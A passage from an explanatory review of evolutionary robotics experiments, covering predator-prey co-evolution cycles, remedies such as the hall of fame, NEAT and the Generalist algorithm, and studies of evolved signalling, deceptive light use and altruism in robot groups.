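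In the first experiment, a player's genome was three numbers, the probabilities of playing each move. The populations cycled about every 40 generations, and the plot had clear stripes. In the second, each player was a small program that chose its next move based on the opponent's last one. A single mutation could change a player's behaviour completely or not at all. The populations still cycled, but irregularly, and the plot was a patchwork. In the third experiment, Cartlidge and Bullock kept the small programs but removed selection, so that every player had the same chance of reproducing. The strategies wandered at random, and the plot was again a patchwork. It is therefore impossible to tell from a patchwork alone whether the populations are cycling or drifting at random.

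Nolfi and Floreano had other evidence from watching the champions and plotting each one's average speed against its average distance from its opponents. The prey fell into two clear groups, one slow and one fast, each with members from early and late generations. The predators were harder to sort because they formed a continuous range between two extremes. In the 1997 genomes, champions from distant generations were never genetically similar, even when they scored alike. The populations were apparently evolving the same kinds of behaviour afresh, with different connection strengths each time.

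### The cycle as a game

Nolfi and Floreano explain the cycle with two kinds of strategy on each side. Predators either chase the prey or ambush it, by watching from roughly the same place and attacking only when it is in a vulnerable position. Prey either hide, by keeping still or staying near a wall until they sense a predator, or run, by driving fast around the arena. Each cell in the table lists the predator's score first and the prey's second.

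| | Prey hides | Prey runs |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator chases** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Predator ambushes** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Chasing beats hiding because the prey barely moves and may sense the predator too late. Running beats chasing because the prey is twice as fast. An ambush beats running because the prey eventually drives close to the waiting predator. Hiding beats an ambush because neither robot approaches the other, so the prey wins when time runs out.

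Suppose the predators chase and the prey hide. The prey are losing, but mutants that run escape, so running spreads. Now the predators are losing, and those that ambush do better. Once most predators ambush, running becomes fatal and the prey go back to hiding. The ambushing predators then catch nothing, so chasing spreads again and both populations have returned to their original strategies.

Game theorists call a pair of strategies stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither side can gain by switching on its own. In this table the losing side can always turn its 0 into a 1 by switching, so none of the four pairs is stable.

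The game has an equilibrium if the players can choose at random. A predator that chooses between chasing and ambushing with equal odds wins half its matches on average, whatever the prey does. The same holds for a prey that chooses between hiding and running with equal odds. But the robots' fixed controllers contained no random element of their own, and each population tended to converge on one strategy at a time.

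Biologists know of similar cycles. Cartlidge and Bullock cite the side-blotched lizard, whose males have three mating strategies, each linked to a throat colour. Orange-throated males overpower blue-throated ones, and blue-throated males successfully guard their mates against yellow-throated "sneakers". The sneakers can mate with females in the large territories of the orange-throated males.

The table simplifies the real matches between the robots. Each strategy was a family of similar behaviours, and each had only some probability of beating another. The cycle requires only that each switch raise the switching side's chance of winning.

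In Nolfi and Floreano's best run, the predators began ambushing at generation 10, switched to chasing at about generation 38, and returned to ambushing at generation 57. The prey started running at generation 21, stopped at about generation 36, and started again at generations 58 and 98.

These dates only partly match the table. The prey stopped running while the predators were ambushing, and the predators gave up the ambush about two generations later. This is the expected order, and it fits Nolfi and Floreano's remark that the prey usually switched first and forced the predators to follow. But the prey had started running at generation 21, when the predators were already ambushing, which should have been a losing move according to the table. They did the same at generation 58. The strategies clearly recurred, but a strict four-step loop simplifies what the robots did.

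### Better sensors and more varied arenas

The prey sometimes combined hiding and running. They moved in small circles until they sensed a predator, then drove away quickly. In principle this works against both a chase and an ambush, so it could have ended the cycle. It often failed because the prey sensed the predator too late, especially when the predator came from the rear left or rear right. The prey's sensors were too poor for them to refine this strategy much further, and switching to a different one was an easier way to improve.

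Nolfi and Floreano tested this explanation by giving the prey a camera with a 240-degree view and leaving the other settings unchanged. The master tournament scores of both predators and prey then rose significantly over the generations, both on average and in the best run, although the prey usually beat the predators. Since only the prey's sensors and their connections had changed, this is good evidence that the early cycling resulted partly from the robots' design and not from pursuit and escape as such.

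A second variation made the environment more demanding. Nolfi and Floreano reasoned that a skill such as avoiding obstacles is useful whatever the opponent does. If the arena makes this skill essential, a mutant that switches strategy but loses the skill does badly, so sudden switches should spread less often. They removed the prey's camera and tested every robot in five arenas, twice in each. The arenas ranged from 35 to 60 cm square, three of them contained cylindrical obstacles, and one had an inner wall with a doorway.

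The effect was weaker than the camera's. Scores rose significantly in some runs, but the average over ten runs rose only slightly, and only during the first 20 generations. More varied surroundings seem to delay cycling but not prevent it. Nolfi and Floreano also warn that the more the fixed surroundings determine a robot's fitness, the less the opponent matters, until little co-evolution is left.

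The third variation used the arena where the robots carried lamps and had no cameras. Evolution against fixed champions there easily produced good prey but mostly failed to produce good predators. Each robot sensed the other's lamp through eight light sensors spread around its body, which gave the prey a rough measure of the predator's direction and distance. Most of the co-evolved prey stayed still until the predator was about 10 cm away, then drove off. This drew the predator into a chase it was too slow to win. It also kept the prey from speeding blindly into a distant predator, the weakness that ambushes exploited.

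In this arena, too, average master tournament scores rose significantly. The earliest predators caught almost none of the later prey, whereas in the other experiments even early champions could catch some later prey. The prey's new strategy explains why predators that started from scratch made no progress.

### Whether cycling is the best available outcome

In Nolfi and Floreano's tests with fixed champions, newcomers usually beat the champion, even when it came from the camera and five-arena experiments, where master tournament scores had risen. The newcomers could beat that champion and others like it, but not opponents in general. Perhaps every strategy in this contest has a simple counter, and no strategy works against all opponents. If so, the best a population can do is use whatever works against its current opponents and change when they change. Floreano and colleagues make a similar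 point in the phrase "the optimum is always now". A population that cycles adapts in this way, so Nolfi and Floreano suggest that cycling should count as an optimal solution and not as a failure.

One large test supports the first step of the argument. Floreano and colleagues reduced each of the prey's 22 numbers to its sign, plus or minus, which leaves 2<sup>22</sup>, or 4,194,304, possible prey. They tested every one against nine champion predators, taken from the first eight generations and from generation 20, in almost 40 million simulated matches. The average prey did worse as the predators improved over the first generations. But when the researchers sorted the prey into 100 groups, every group still contained several with a perfect score, whichever predator they faced. All the matches began from the same positions, so some of these prey may be able to escape only from those positions.

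The rest of the argument is weaker, because a strategy can have a counter and still be better than its predecessors. A predator that catches 90 out of 100 varied prey is more capable than one that catches 50, even if someone can breed a new prey that escapes it. The tests with fixed champions suggest that no robot was unbeatable, but they do not rule out that robots could keep getting better on average, and the camera experiment suggests that they could.

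The loss of wall avoidance is also hard to describe as optimal. A predator that kept this skill would probably have caught slow prey just as well, and would have had an advantage when the prey returned to the walls. The skill disappeared because it made no difference to fitness for a few generations, not because losing it helped.

Nolfi and Floreano's argument also implies that the cycles should get shorter over time. If populations have to keep changing strategy, selection should favour genomes that a few mutations can switch from one strategy to another. The cycles did not get shorter in their best run, where the prey returned to running after 37 generations the first time and 40 the second. Two intervals from a single run are very little evidence either way, and the researchers called the idea a hypothesis.

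They also expected cycling to favour robots that can change strategy within their own lifetime. Such a robot would need only several simple strategies and a way to pick the right one, rather than one strategy that works against every opponent. In a related experiment in 1997, Floreano and Nolfi had already compared three kinds of controller with genomes of the same length. In the first, connection strengths stayed fixed for life. In the second, part of the genome set how much random noise disturbed each connection. In the third, each connection started at a random strength and changed during the match according to a learning rule and a learning rate that the genome specified.

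Prey used the noise in their controllers to move unpredictably, while predators pursued better with controllers whose connections changed during the match. One would expect unpredictable prey from the payoff table, since random choice protects a player from opponents that adapt to its habits. But in 1998, Nolfi and Floreano still described the evidence for robots that select the right strategy during a match as preliminary.

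More recent work has weakened the case that cycling is the best available outcome. Nolfi and Pagliuca reported in 2025 that predators and prey made global progress in the long term under all four of the selection methods they compared, most of which rely on archives of past opponents. Their runs lasted 75 billion simulated time steps, compared with at most 100 million for a 1998 run. The results show that pursuit and escape leave room for lasting improvement, though they do not prove that a Khepera with blind sides and 22 adjustable numbers could have done the same.

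## Methods that stop the cycling and produce lasting progress

In the 1998 experiments, a robot's fitness depended only on the champions of the last ten generations, so a strategy that had once failed could return as soon as the opponents that used to beat it had gone. Most remedies for cycling change which opponents count towards fitness, so that returning to a failed strategy no longer raises fitness.

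### The hall of fame

Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the best-known remedy, the hall of fame, in 1997. Evolutionary algorithms already kept successful individuals as parents. Rosin and Belew also kept the best individual from each generation in an archive of test opponents.

The payoff table for chasing, ambushing, hiding and running shows why this discourages opportunistic changes, which help against current opponents but hurt against others. When every current predator chases, running spreads among the prey. If half of the test predators are instead ambushers from the archive, hiding and running each win half of the matches, so a prey gains nothing by switching between them. It can do better only with a strategy that works against both kinds of predator, such as the combination of hiding and running that some prey tried.

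Nolfi and Floreano tried the hall of fame on their simulated Kheperas in 1998. They drew each robot's ten opponents at random from all previous generations and left everything else unchanged. Over ten runs, the master tournament scores rose steadily and came close to the maximum. The robots used the same kinds of strategy as before but kept them for longer, so selection could refine them. Even in the best run, the prey had two periods when they lost to most predators from only a few generations earlier.

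The master tournament is a biased test of this method because its opponents are the same champions that the hall of fame supplies during evolution. Nolfi and Floreano therefore also tested the best predator and prey from each hall-of-fame run against the best robots from ten runs of standard co-evolution. The hall-of-fame robots tended to win, but by less than expected from their tournament scores, and the results varied widely between runs.

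When the prey had cameras, the hall of fame again raised the master tournament scores, especially those of the prey. But in matches between the two methods, the robots from standard co-evolution now tended to win. Only one of the four comparisons favoured the hall of fame, whose predators caught standard prey more often than they caught hall-of-fame prey. Simione and Nolfi later cited the 1998 experiments as if the hall of fame had done worse in general, but this was true only for the robots with cameras. In that setup, standard co-evolution already produced a fairly long arms race, so the hall of fame had less cycling to prevent.

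Nolfi and Floreano also explain how an archive can hinder co-evolution. After *g* generations it holds *g* champions, and only ten of them come from the last ten generations. A robot that draws ten opponents at random therefore meets 100/*g* recent ones on average, which is ten at generation 10, one at generation 100, and 0.1 at generation 1,000. A new way to beat the current opponents raises a robot's score less and less, while any loss to an old champion lowers it as much as before. Since the old champions never adapt, co-evolution slowly turns into ordinary evolution against a fixed test.

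Simione and Nolfi add that a large archive may still hold only a few kinds of opponent, which can lead robots to settle on a local optimum early. De Jong's Maxsolve algorithm (2005) limits the archive's size, rejects duplicates, and lets a strong newcomer replace the weakest member.

Competing against past opponents reduces cycling in other contests. In *Digital Red Queen*, where programs battle each other, lengthening the history of opponents from one to ten cut the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles by 77%.

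### A duel between growing networks

An archive can keep an old skill useful, but the robot's controller also needs the capacity for new ones. The Kheperas' controllers had a fixed structure, so a mutation that produced a new behaviour usually had to alter connections that an old behaviour depended on. Stanley and Miikkulainen (2004) instead let the networks grow in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification*.

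NEAT starts with networks that connect the sensors directly to the motors. Mutations can change the strength of a connection, add a new connection, or split an existing one by inserting a neuron. After a split, the connection into the new neuron has a strength of 1 and the connection out of it keeps the old strength, so the robot's behaviour hardly changes at first. New structure usually lowers fitness until selection has adjusted it, so NEAT groups similar networks into species and makes them compete mainly within their own species. This gives new structure time to become useful.

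Stanley and Miikkulainen tested NEAT in a duel between two simulated robots similar to Kheperas. The robots started on opposite sides of a room, facing away from each other. Moving and turning used energy, and eating food found in the room restored some of it. When the robots collided, the one with more energy won. Each robot could sense food, walls, its opponent and the difference between their energy levels. A good player had to forage, attack and escape, and switch between these at the right moment.

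The experiment used two populations of 256 networks. In every generation, each network played 12 opponents twice each, once from each side of the room. Four of the opponents were the champions of the best species in the other population, and the other eight came from a hall of fame.

To measure progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen used a dominance tournament. In each generation, the champions of the two populations play 288 games with different arrangements of food, and the winner represents that generation. The first generation's winner is the first dominant strategy. A later winner becomes the next dominant strategy only if it beats every previous one, each over 288 games.

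This rule keeps circular results off the list. A network that beats the fourth dominant strategy but loses to the third does not qualify. A master tournament, by contrast, only counts victories. If strategy A beats 499 of 500 opponents and strategy B beats 498, A ranks higher even if B beats A. But because the dominance list omits every champion that fails to qualify, it would not show a population cycling for 50 generations between two entries.

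In 13 runs of 500 generations, the growing networks reached an average of 15.2 dominance levels. The number of connections in the dominant networks tripled, and they gained almost six hidden neurons, which lie between the sensors and the motors. This growth was not automatic, since the populations contained networks both much smaller and larger than the dominant ones when Stanley and Miikkulainen chose the winners of games at random.

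They also ran the duel 20 times with networks that could not grow. To compare the methods, they took the top strategy from each run and found the highest level in the growing networks' dominance lists that it could beat. A strategy that could beat the 13th of 15 levels, for example, scored 13/15, or 86.7%. The last column of the table gives the generation at which growing networks reached the same standard.

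| Networks | Runs | Dominance levels | Average score | Equivalent generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 13 | 15.2 | 91.4% | 343 |
| Fixed, 10 hidden neurons | 3 | 12.0 | 40.4% | 24 |
| Fixed, 5 hidden neurons | 7 | 13.0 | 80.3% | 159 |
| Fixed, with the structure of the best grown network | 5 | 14.0 | 82.4% | 193 |
| Large at first, then shrinking | 5 | 23.2 | 57.3% | 56 |

All five versions used a hall of fame, so it cannot explain the differences between them. The final structure cannot explain them either, because networks that started with the best structure produced by growth still did worse than networks that grew. Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that growth helps because evolution can adjust a few connections first and then add more to a network that already works.

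The shrinking networks passed the most dominance levels but were still weak, because each level was only a small improvement on the last. The number of levels is therefore a poor measure for comparing methods. The average score is a better measure, though it may favour growing networks, since it uses only their lists. Still, none of the fixed networks with ten hidden neurons could beat the top strategy of any growing run.

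One species shows how the growth helped. At generation 100, its best robot followed its opponent even when it had less energy than the opponent, which left it open to attack. By generation 200, a change in connection strength alone had led the robots to rest when they were behind on energy, so that the opponent wasted its own. By generation 267, a new neuron let them switch to an all-out attack without losing the resting behaviour. Another neuron, present by generation 315, improved the timing of the attacks.

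### Holding back some of the opponents

Simione and Nolfi's Generalist algorithm, from 2019, needs no archive. It applies a standard precaution from machine learning, where researchers train a model on part of their data and check it on the rest. Each population has 80 robots. When the predators' turn comes, one phase of the algorithm runs like this:

1. The computer sorts the 80 prey into ten groups, so that the prey in each group do well and badly against the same predators. It picks the fittest prey from each group.
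2. For each of these ten prey, it picks the predator that does best against it.
3. The chosen predators evolve against the chosen prey for 100 generations. In each generation every predator produces one mutated copy, which replaces its parent if it scores at least as well.
4. The ten evolved predators and the 80 original ones then face all 80 prey, including the 70 that played no part in step 3. Success against strong prey counts for more.
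5. The best 80 of the 90 predators form the new population.

The roles of the two populations swap every 500 generations.

Suppose a predator starts with an average score of 0.50 against all 80 prey. After step 3, it scores 0.80 against its ten training opponents but only 0.40 against the other 70. Ignoring the weighting, its new average is (10 × 0.80 + 70 × 0.40)/80 = 0.45. It has improved against the prey it evolved with, but it now ranks below the original version, so the algorithm is likely to discard it.

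Simione and Nolfi tested the algorithm on simulated MarXbots, round robots 17 cm across, in an arena three metres square. They ran it five times for 150,000 generations each, compared with 100 generations in 1998. At the end, the predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The prey scored about 0.75 against predators of their own generation and about 0.9 against predators from generation 10,000. Against opponents from the end of the same run, predators improved significantly until generation 80,000 and prey until generation 120,000.

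In a control condition, all 80 robots on each side evolved against all 80 opponents. These runs showed no evidence of historical or global progress, and neither did runs in which Simione and Nolfi put a cylindrical obstacle in the middle of the arena. The Generalist algorithm made progress with or without the obstacle, so the more complex surroundings made little difference here.

Simione and Nolfi attribute the success to the filtering in steps 4 and 5. This may not be the whole explanation, because robots in the control condition also faced 80 opponents, which should have discouraged opportunistic changes there too. Unlike the control, the Generalist algorithm replaces at most ten of its 80 robots per phase, so old strategies can survive in the population for a long time, much as they would in an archive, and the opponents change more slowly. Simione and Nolfi cite evidence that robots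 evolve better when their surroundings change at a moderate rate, but they didn't test the filtering separately from the slower change.

A simplified version of the algorithm was used to test the effect of selecting varied and strong opponents. It trained on the ten best opponents, whatever their type, and gave no extra weight to success against strong ones. It still produced long-term progress, but its final robots were weaker than those from the full algorithm.

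### Whether better robots behave in more complex ways

The duelling robots became stronger as their networks grew, but a larger controller does not necessarily produce more complex behaviour. Simione and Nolfi measured the behaviour itself. They recorded each robot's forward speed *v* and turning speed *w* at every time step and calculated how much the two changed on average over the *s* steps of a trial:

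*c* = (1/2*s*) Σ (|*v*<sub>t</sub> − *v*<sub>t−1</sub>| + |*w*<sub>t</sub> − *w*<sub>t−1</sub>|)

A predator that drives in a smooth circle scores close to zero, while one that keeps reversing to block its prey's escape routes scores much higher.

Under the full Generalist algorithm, complexity rose significantly until generation 90,000 and correlated strongly with performance against the final opponents (0.90 for predators and 0.95 for prey). In the control runs, which made no progress, complexity did not change significantly and its correlation with performance was close to zero.

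These correlations call for some caution because any two quantities that rise over the same generations will be correlated, and a robot that jerked about aimlessly would also get a high complexity score. Simione and Nolfi also found that individual improvements could make behaviour more complex, leave it unchanged or simplify it, though those that added complexity were more common.

In 2025, Anne and colleagues distinguished controller size from behavioural complexity in a simulated battle between two armies. Every soldier in an army followed the same decision tree, and the researchers measured behavioural complexity by how varied the soldiers' actions were. When selection rewarded only novelty, the trees kept growing, but the behaviour ranked only fifth in complexity among seven versions of the algorithm. When selection favoured small trees as a secondary goal, the behaviour became simpler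 and the armies fought worse. Some parts of a tree that made no difference at first were apparently useful later.

The same study contains a rare example of an arms race in which both sides visibly respond. In one run, the share of red armies that targeted the weakest enemy archer rose from 0% to 40%. Over nearly the same generations, the share of blue armies that healed their archers rose from 1% to 30%. Neither tactic became common in the other two runs, so this arms race was not predictable even under identical rules.

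### Four methods over 75 billion time steps

Nolfi and Pagliuca (2025) compared these remedies most directly, again using simulated MarXbots. They ran each of four methods ten times, for 75 billion time steps per run.

The Archive method is the plain hall of fame. Maxsolve\* adapts De Jong's algorithm to contests in which A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C. Its archive holds up to 25,000 robots. When the archive is full, the computer removes robots that do no better than some other member against opponents from any phase of the run. In Archive\*, ten separate populations on each side add their champions to a shared archive, which makes the archive more varied. The fourth method is a modified Generalist algorithm with phases of 20 generations.

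At the end, Nolfi and Pagliuca chose the best predator and the best prey from each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey. They scored each match by the time until contact, as in the 1997 experiments. The table gives the averages.

| Method | Source of the ten opponents | Predators | Prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | All past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve\* | Past champions, after removal of weaker ones | 0.335 | 0.552 |
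| Archive\* | Past champions of ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | The current population of 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

On both sides, the Generalist robots did significantly better than all the others. Archive\* also did significantly better than Archive, which suggests that variety makes an archive more useful. The difference between Maxsolve\* and Archive was not significant. Individual results varied greatly, with standard deviations of about 0.4.

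Nolfi and Pagliuca divided each run into ten phases and compared robots across them. Only the Generalist algorithm produced progress in every phase. With the other three, the robots sometimes got worse. For example, the final Archive and Maxsolve\* robots did better the older their opponents were, up to four phases back, but not consistently beyond that.

The comparison did not include standard co-evolution without a remedy, so it ranks the four methods but cannot show how much cycling each one prevented. All four used the same breeding method, which may have helped. It makes 40 slightly altered copies of a parent and shifts the parent toward the copies that scored well. Each shift keeps some of the momentum of earlier shifts, which Nolfi and Pagliuca think makes robots more likely to remain effective against past opponents.

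The Generalist algorithm has beaten alternatives in two studies that implemented it differently, which makes the result more credible. But Nolfi helped develop the algorithm and co-wrote both studies, and the studies used the same kind of robot and the same task. Nolfi and Pagliuca say the result still needs testing in other contests.

### Cross-tests and the predator that spun in place

In addition to the matches between all 40 champions, Nolfi and Pagliuca compared pairs of methods with cross-tests, in which robots from one set of independent runs face opponents from another. For example, if ten predators evolved with method 1 score an average of 0.55 against prey from method 2 and 0.43 against prey from method 1, their cross-test value is the first score minus the second, or 0.12. The predators are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the prey, and a positive value means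 that method 1 produces prey that are harder to catch. Swapping the roles gives the same comparison for predators.

By this measure, the Generalist prey were better than the other three methods' prey by 0.12 to 0.14, and the Generalist predators were better than the other methods' predators by 0.23 to 0.27.

Cross-tests can estimate global progress because a robot that has only adapted to the opponents in its own run has no particular advantage against robots from another run. If late robots do better than early ones against these unfamiliar opponents, they have probably learned something that works more widely.

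This is not proof, because independent runs share the same robot bodies, arena, type of controller and method of breeding, so they may all fail to produce the kind of opponent that would expose a weakness. Simione and Nolfi acknowledge that the 70 opponents held back by the Generalist algorithm have the same limitation. They argue that the number of solutions that work in many different conditions falls rapidly as more conditions are added. A robot that beats enough varied opponents is therefore likely to have a general strategy.

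The 2025 champions showed both general skill and narrow weaknesses. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 prey from the other methods. Many champions could drive forwards and backwards and changed direction to suit the situation. But another Generalist predator, which was effective against most prey, failed against one whose back-and-forth movement made the predator spin in place. A different predator repeated an easily avoided attack whenever a certain prey circled it anticlockwise.

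An average over 40 opponents can hide failures like these. That may not matter much for a predator that only needs to catch most prey, but it is a serious problem if an opponent can find the weakness and exploit it every time.

### Sets of specialists

Some researchers do not consider cycling a problem. In the simulated battles of *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), attackers who came from the sides forced the defenders to spread out. This encouraged the attackers to advance in tandem, and the defenders then had to learn to concentrate on one target. The study treats this constant change as desirable because it keeps the agents from settling on a single brittle strategy. That works only if the agents keep what they have learned, unlike the Khepera predators that lost the ability to avoid walls.

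Another approach is to keep many strategies instead of looking for one that beats everything. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (Anne, Turati and colleagues, 2026) extends the algorithm from the soft-robot wrestling experiment. The original chose the next opponents by how different their matches looked. In one of the new versions, every candidate plays all the opponents from the previous round, and the computer records which opponents each candidate beats most easily and which give it the most trouble. It then groups candidates with similar results and picks the best from each group, much as the Generalist algorithm selects its training opponents.

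One of the test problems was a chase between a fast cat that turns slowly and a slow mouse that can turn instantly. With the new selection method, the best cat in a typical run beat 56.7% of all the mice, compared to 42.0% with the original method. This is some independent support for choosing opponents by whom they beat, although the algorithm was different and the task was simpler.

No cat could catch every mouse. A score below 0.5 meant that the mouse had escaped, and even the cat with the best worst-case result scored only 0.40 against its hardest opponent. In the video game Pong, every player lost at least one match without scoring a point. Anne and colleagues also found that, across the three problems they tested, one to three opponents were typically enough to beat every member of an evolved set at least once. These results agree with Nolfi and Floreano's suspicion that every strategy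 in a chase may have a simple counter.

As a group, however, the cats had no such gap. For every mouse in the tournament, the typical set contained at least one cat that scored 0.81 or more, meaning it caught the mouse well before time ran out. A robot with access to the whole set would still have to recognise its opponent quickly enough to pick the right strategy, which Anne and colleagues did not test.

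## Groups of robots that evolve signals, deception and altruism

Robots in the same group can help each other as well as compete, unlike a predator and its prey. Between 2007 and 2012, Dario Floreano, Laurent Keller and their colleagues in Lausanne published a series of experiments in which each robot's group mates were the most important part of its environment. They evolved the robots' controllers in simulation and then ran some of them on physical robots.

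Floreano and Keller distinguish cooperation, which increases the fitness of both the helper and the robot it helps, from altruism, which increases the recipient's fitness but reduces the helper's. Altruism is harder to explain, because a robot that helps in this way should leave fewer offspring than one that does not.

### Tokens for one robot and tokens for all

The token-pushing task allows altruism because only the large tokens, which take two robots to move, earn a point for everyone in the group of ten. Two robots with time to move one token each could push two small ones, scoring 1 point each and 2 for the group. If they pushed a large token together instead, they would still score 1 point each, but the group would score 10. They would gain nothing extra for the harder job of lining up with each other. A third robot that pushed a small token in the meantime would score more than either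 of them, with 1 point from its own token and 1 from the large one.

Waibel, Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, compared groups of ten clones with groups of ten unrelated robots, whose genomes were no more alike than those of any two robots in the population. They also compared selecting parents by their own scores with selecting them by their group's total score. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times for 300 generations, using 100 groups and an arena that held six small tokens and four large ones.

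In three of the combinations, the robots collected a larger share of the large tokens than of the small ones. The exception was unrelated robots selected as individuals, which collected most of the small tokens and very few large ones. Clones behaved the same way under both kinds of selection, because it makes no difference which of ten identical genomes the computer copies.

Waibel and colleagues then changed the reward partway through a run, using unrelated robots selected as individuals. For the first 300 generations, a large token earned five points for each of the two robots that pushed it and nothing for the others. The robots collected mainly large tokens. From generation 300, a large token earned one point for each of the ten robots in the group. By generation 500, the robots collected mainly small tokens, and their average score had fallen significantly. Selection favoured robots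 that scored more than their competitors at the time, even though the population ended up with less. Some robots continued to push large tokens only because their controllers could not reliably tell the two sizes apart.

Whether clones do best depends on the task. When the arena held only small tokens, unrelated robots selected as individuals did best, apparently because 1,000 different robots provide ten times as many genomes to test as 100 groups of clones. The advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues equalised the number of genomes. When the arena held only large tokens, the best groups of clones scored up to 70% more than the best unrelated groups.

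Selecting whole groups of unrelated robots generally worked badly. A group's score is an unreliable guide to which genomes to copy, because a good genome can end up in a poor group and a poor one can benefit from good group mates.

### Lights near food and poison

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues had already used the same four combinations to study signals in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007). Ten robots searched for food in an arena three metres square. Food and poison stood near opposite corners and gave off the same red light, which the robots could see from anywhere. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper disc under each, which was grey for food and black for poison. It gained a point for every 50 milliseconds at the food and lost one for every 50 milliseconds at the poison.

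Each robot could also light up a blue ring around its body. Doing so did not directly change its fitness score. But a robot that lit up at the food could attract competitors, and only eight of the ten robots could fit around the food.

The controller connected ten inputs directly to three outputs, two for the robot's tracks and one for the light. Floreano and colleagues ran each combination 20 times for 500 generations, and repeated all the runs with the blue lights disabled. The table compares foraging with and without the lights.

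| Group members | Selection of | Use of blue light | Effect of the lights on foraging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | Whole groups | Marked the food in 12 runs and the poison in 8 | Better |
| Clones | Individuals | Marked the food or the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Whole groups | Marked the food or the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Shone mainly away from the food in all 20 runs | Worse |

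Honest signals therefore evolved in three of the four conditions. In the remaining one, the robots would have been better off without lights.

A signal only helps if other robots respond to it correctly. When whole groups of clones were selected together, the robots drove towards blue light in all 12 runs where it marked the food and avoided it in seven of the eight runs where it marked the poison. Marking the food worked better, with an average score of about 260 compared with 197, probably because a robot can keep signalling for as long as it feeds. Even so, no population in this condition switched systems during the last 200 generations. Changing only the signal or only the response would have ruined the communication, so a population could not move gradually to the better system.

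In the other two honest conditions, robots that marked the poison lit up for only 18% or 24% of their time there, compared with 82% among clones selected as groups. These populations had less to lose by switching to marking the food, and four of them did switch.

Floreano and colleagues call the behaviour of the unrelated, individually selected robots deceptive. Deception here is defined by who gains and who loses, so a robot with 30 connections can deceive others without having any idea of what they know. The researchers were surprised that the robots still drove towards blue light in 17 of the 20 runs, even though it shone mainly in the wrong places.

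They suggested that the attraction to blue light came first. Early robots lit up at random. As more robots evolved to find the food and stay there, more blue light came from that corner, and robots that drove towards it found food sooner. Once most robots drove towards blue light, shining a light elsewhere reduced the competition at the food.

### Why unrelated robots never hid the food completely

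Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this account on unrelated robots selected as individuals. They first made the robots emit blue light at random, half of the time. From the third generation, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots drove towards blue light. Robots can thus reveal where the food is just by gathering there, without any evolved signal.

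Mitri and colleagues then let the use of the light evolve. To measure how much the light revealed, they divided each robot's view into four quarters and ranked these by how much blue light they contained. Until the robot reached the food, they recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest, and so on. If those shares of time are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>, the information *I* is:

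*I* = (*H*<sub>max</sub> − *H*) / *H*<sub>max</sub>, where *H* = −Σ *p*<sub>q</sub> ln *p*<sub>q</sub> and *H*<sub>max</sub> = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

*H* is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. *I* is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter, and 1 if it is always in the quarter with the same rank. A value of 0.12 could mean that the food is in the brightest quarter 52% of the time and in each of the others 16% of the time.

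The information rose to a peak of 0.12 at generation 16 and then fell steeply until generation 46. After generation 52, robots lit up less often near the food than near the poison, and in almost every generation they also lit up less near the food than in the rest of the arena. But the information never reached zero, and the robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the runs ended at generation 500.

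Light could still point to the food, according to a rough calculation. In the last ten generations, robots at the food lit up 13% of the time on average. If eight robots are there, about one of them is lit at any moment, within the 2.4% of the arena that the paper disc covers. Even if the other two robots shine constantly, their light is spread over almost all the rest of the arena, so the food is still about 20 times brighter per unit of area.

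The outcome was therefore closer to concealment than to a consistent lie. But the robots in the 2007 experiment foraged worse with lights than without them, so light emitted away from the food probably misled some of them.

Mitri and colleagues attribute the robots' failure to stop lighting up entirely at the food to a feedback loop. When blue light is informative, other robots respond strongly to it, so a robot that lights up at the food quickly loses space to competitors. As robots light up less there, the light becomes less informative, the others respond less, and a robot that still lights up loses less by it. Eventually, mutations restore the light about as fast as selection removes it.

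The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Selection against light near the food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. In another test, Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate a hundredfold from generation 250. Robots then lit up near the food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as expected if mutations were maintaining the light. But the amount of information did not fall, because the robots also became better at finding the food and more of them gathered there.

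Weak selection also left the robots very different from one another. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of them never lit up near the food, while 11.2% lit up there more than half the time. About a third avoided blue light. Someone who examined only a few of them could easily get the wrong idea of the population.

### Hamilton's rule with numbers

The biologist W. D. Hamilton explained in 1964 how altruism can evolve. An altruist's genes can spread if the robots or animals it helps carry the same genes. In Hamilton's rule, altruism spreads if

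*rb* > *c*

where *c* is the fitness the altruist gives up, *b* is the fitness the receivers gain, and *r* is how closely the altruist and the receivers are related.

Relatedness depends on how many more genes robots share with their group mates than with the robots they compete against. If every robot in the population had nearly the same genome, two group mates would still have a relatedness of about zero, because they would be no more alike than two competitors.

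Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, designed a task in which they could set all three quantities in the rule. Groups of eight robots pushed eight food items to a wall. An extra output in each controller determined whether the robot kept the reward and gained *c* points, or gave it away, in which case the other seven robots shared *b* points equally.

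Suppose *c* is 1 and *b* is 4. A group's relatedness is the probability that two different robots picked from it at random are clones.

- In a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot, the chance is (7 × 6)/(8 × 7) = 0.75. Giving an item away costs 1 point and brings 0.75 × 4 = 3 points to copies of the same genome, so altruism spreads.
- In a group with three robots of one genome, three of another and two of a third, the chance is (3 × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(8 × 7) = 0.25. The gain is 0.25 × 4 = 1 point, exactly equal to the cost, so selection favours neither choice.
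- In a group of unrelated robots, the gain is 0 and altruism disappears.

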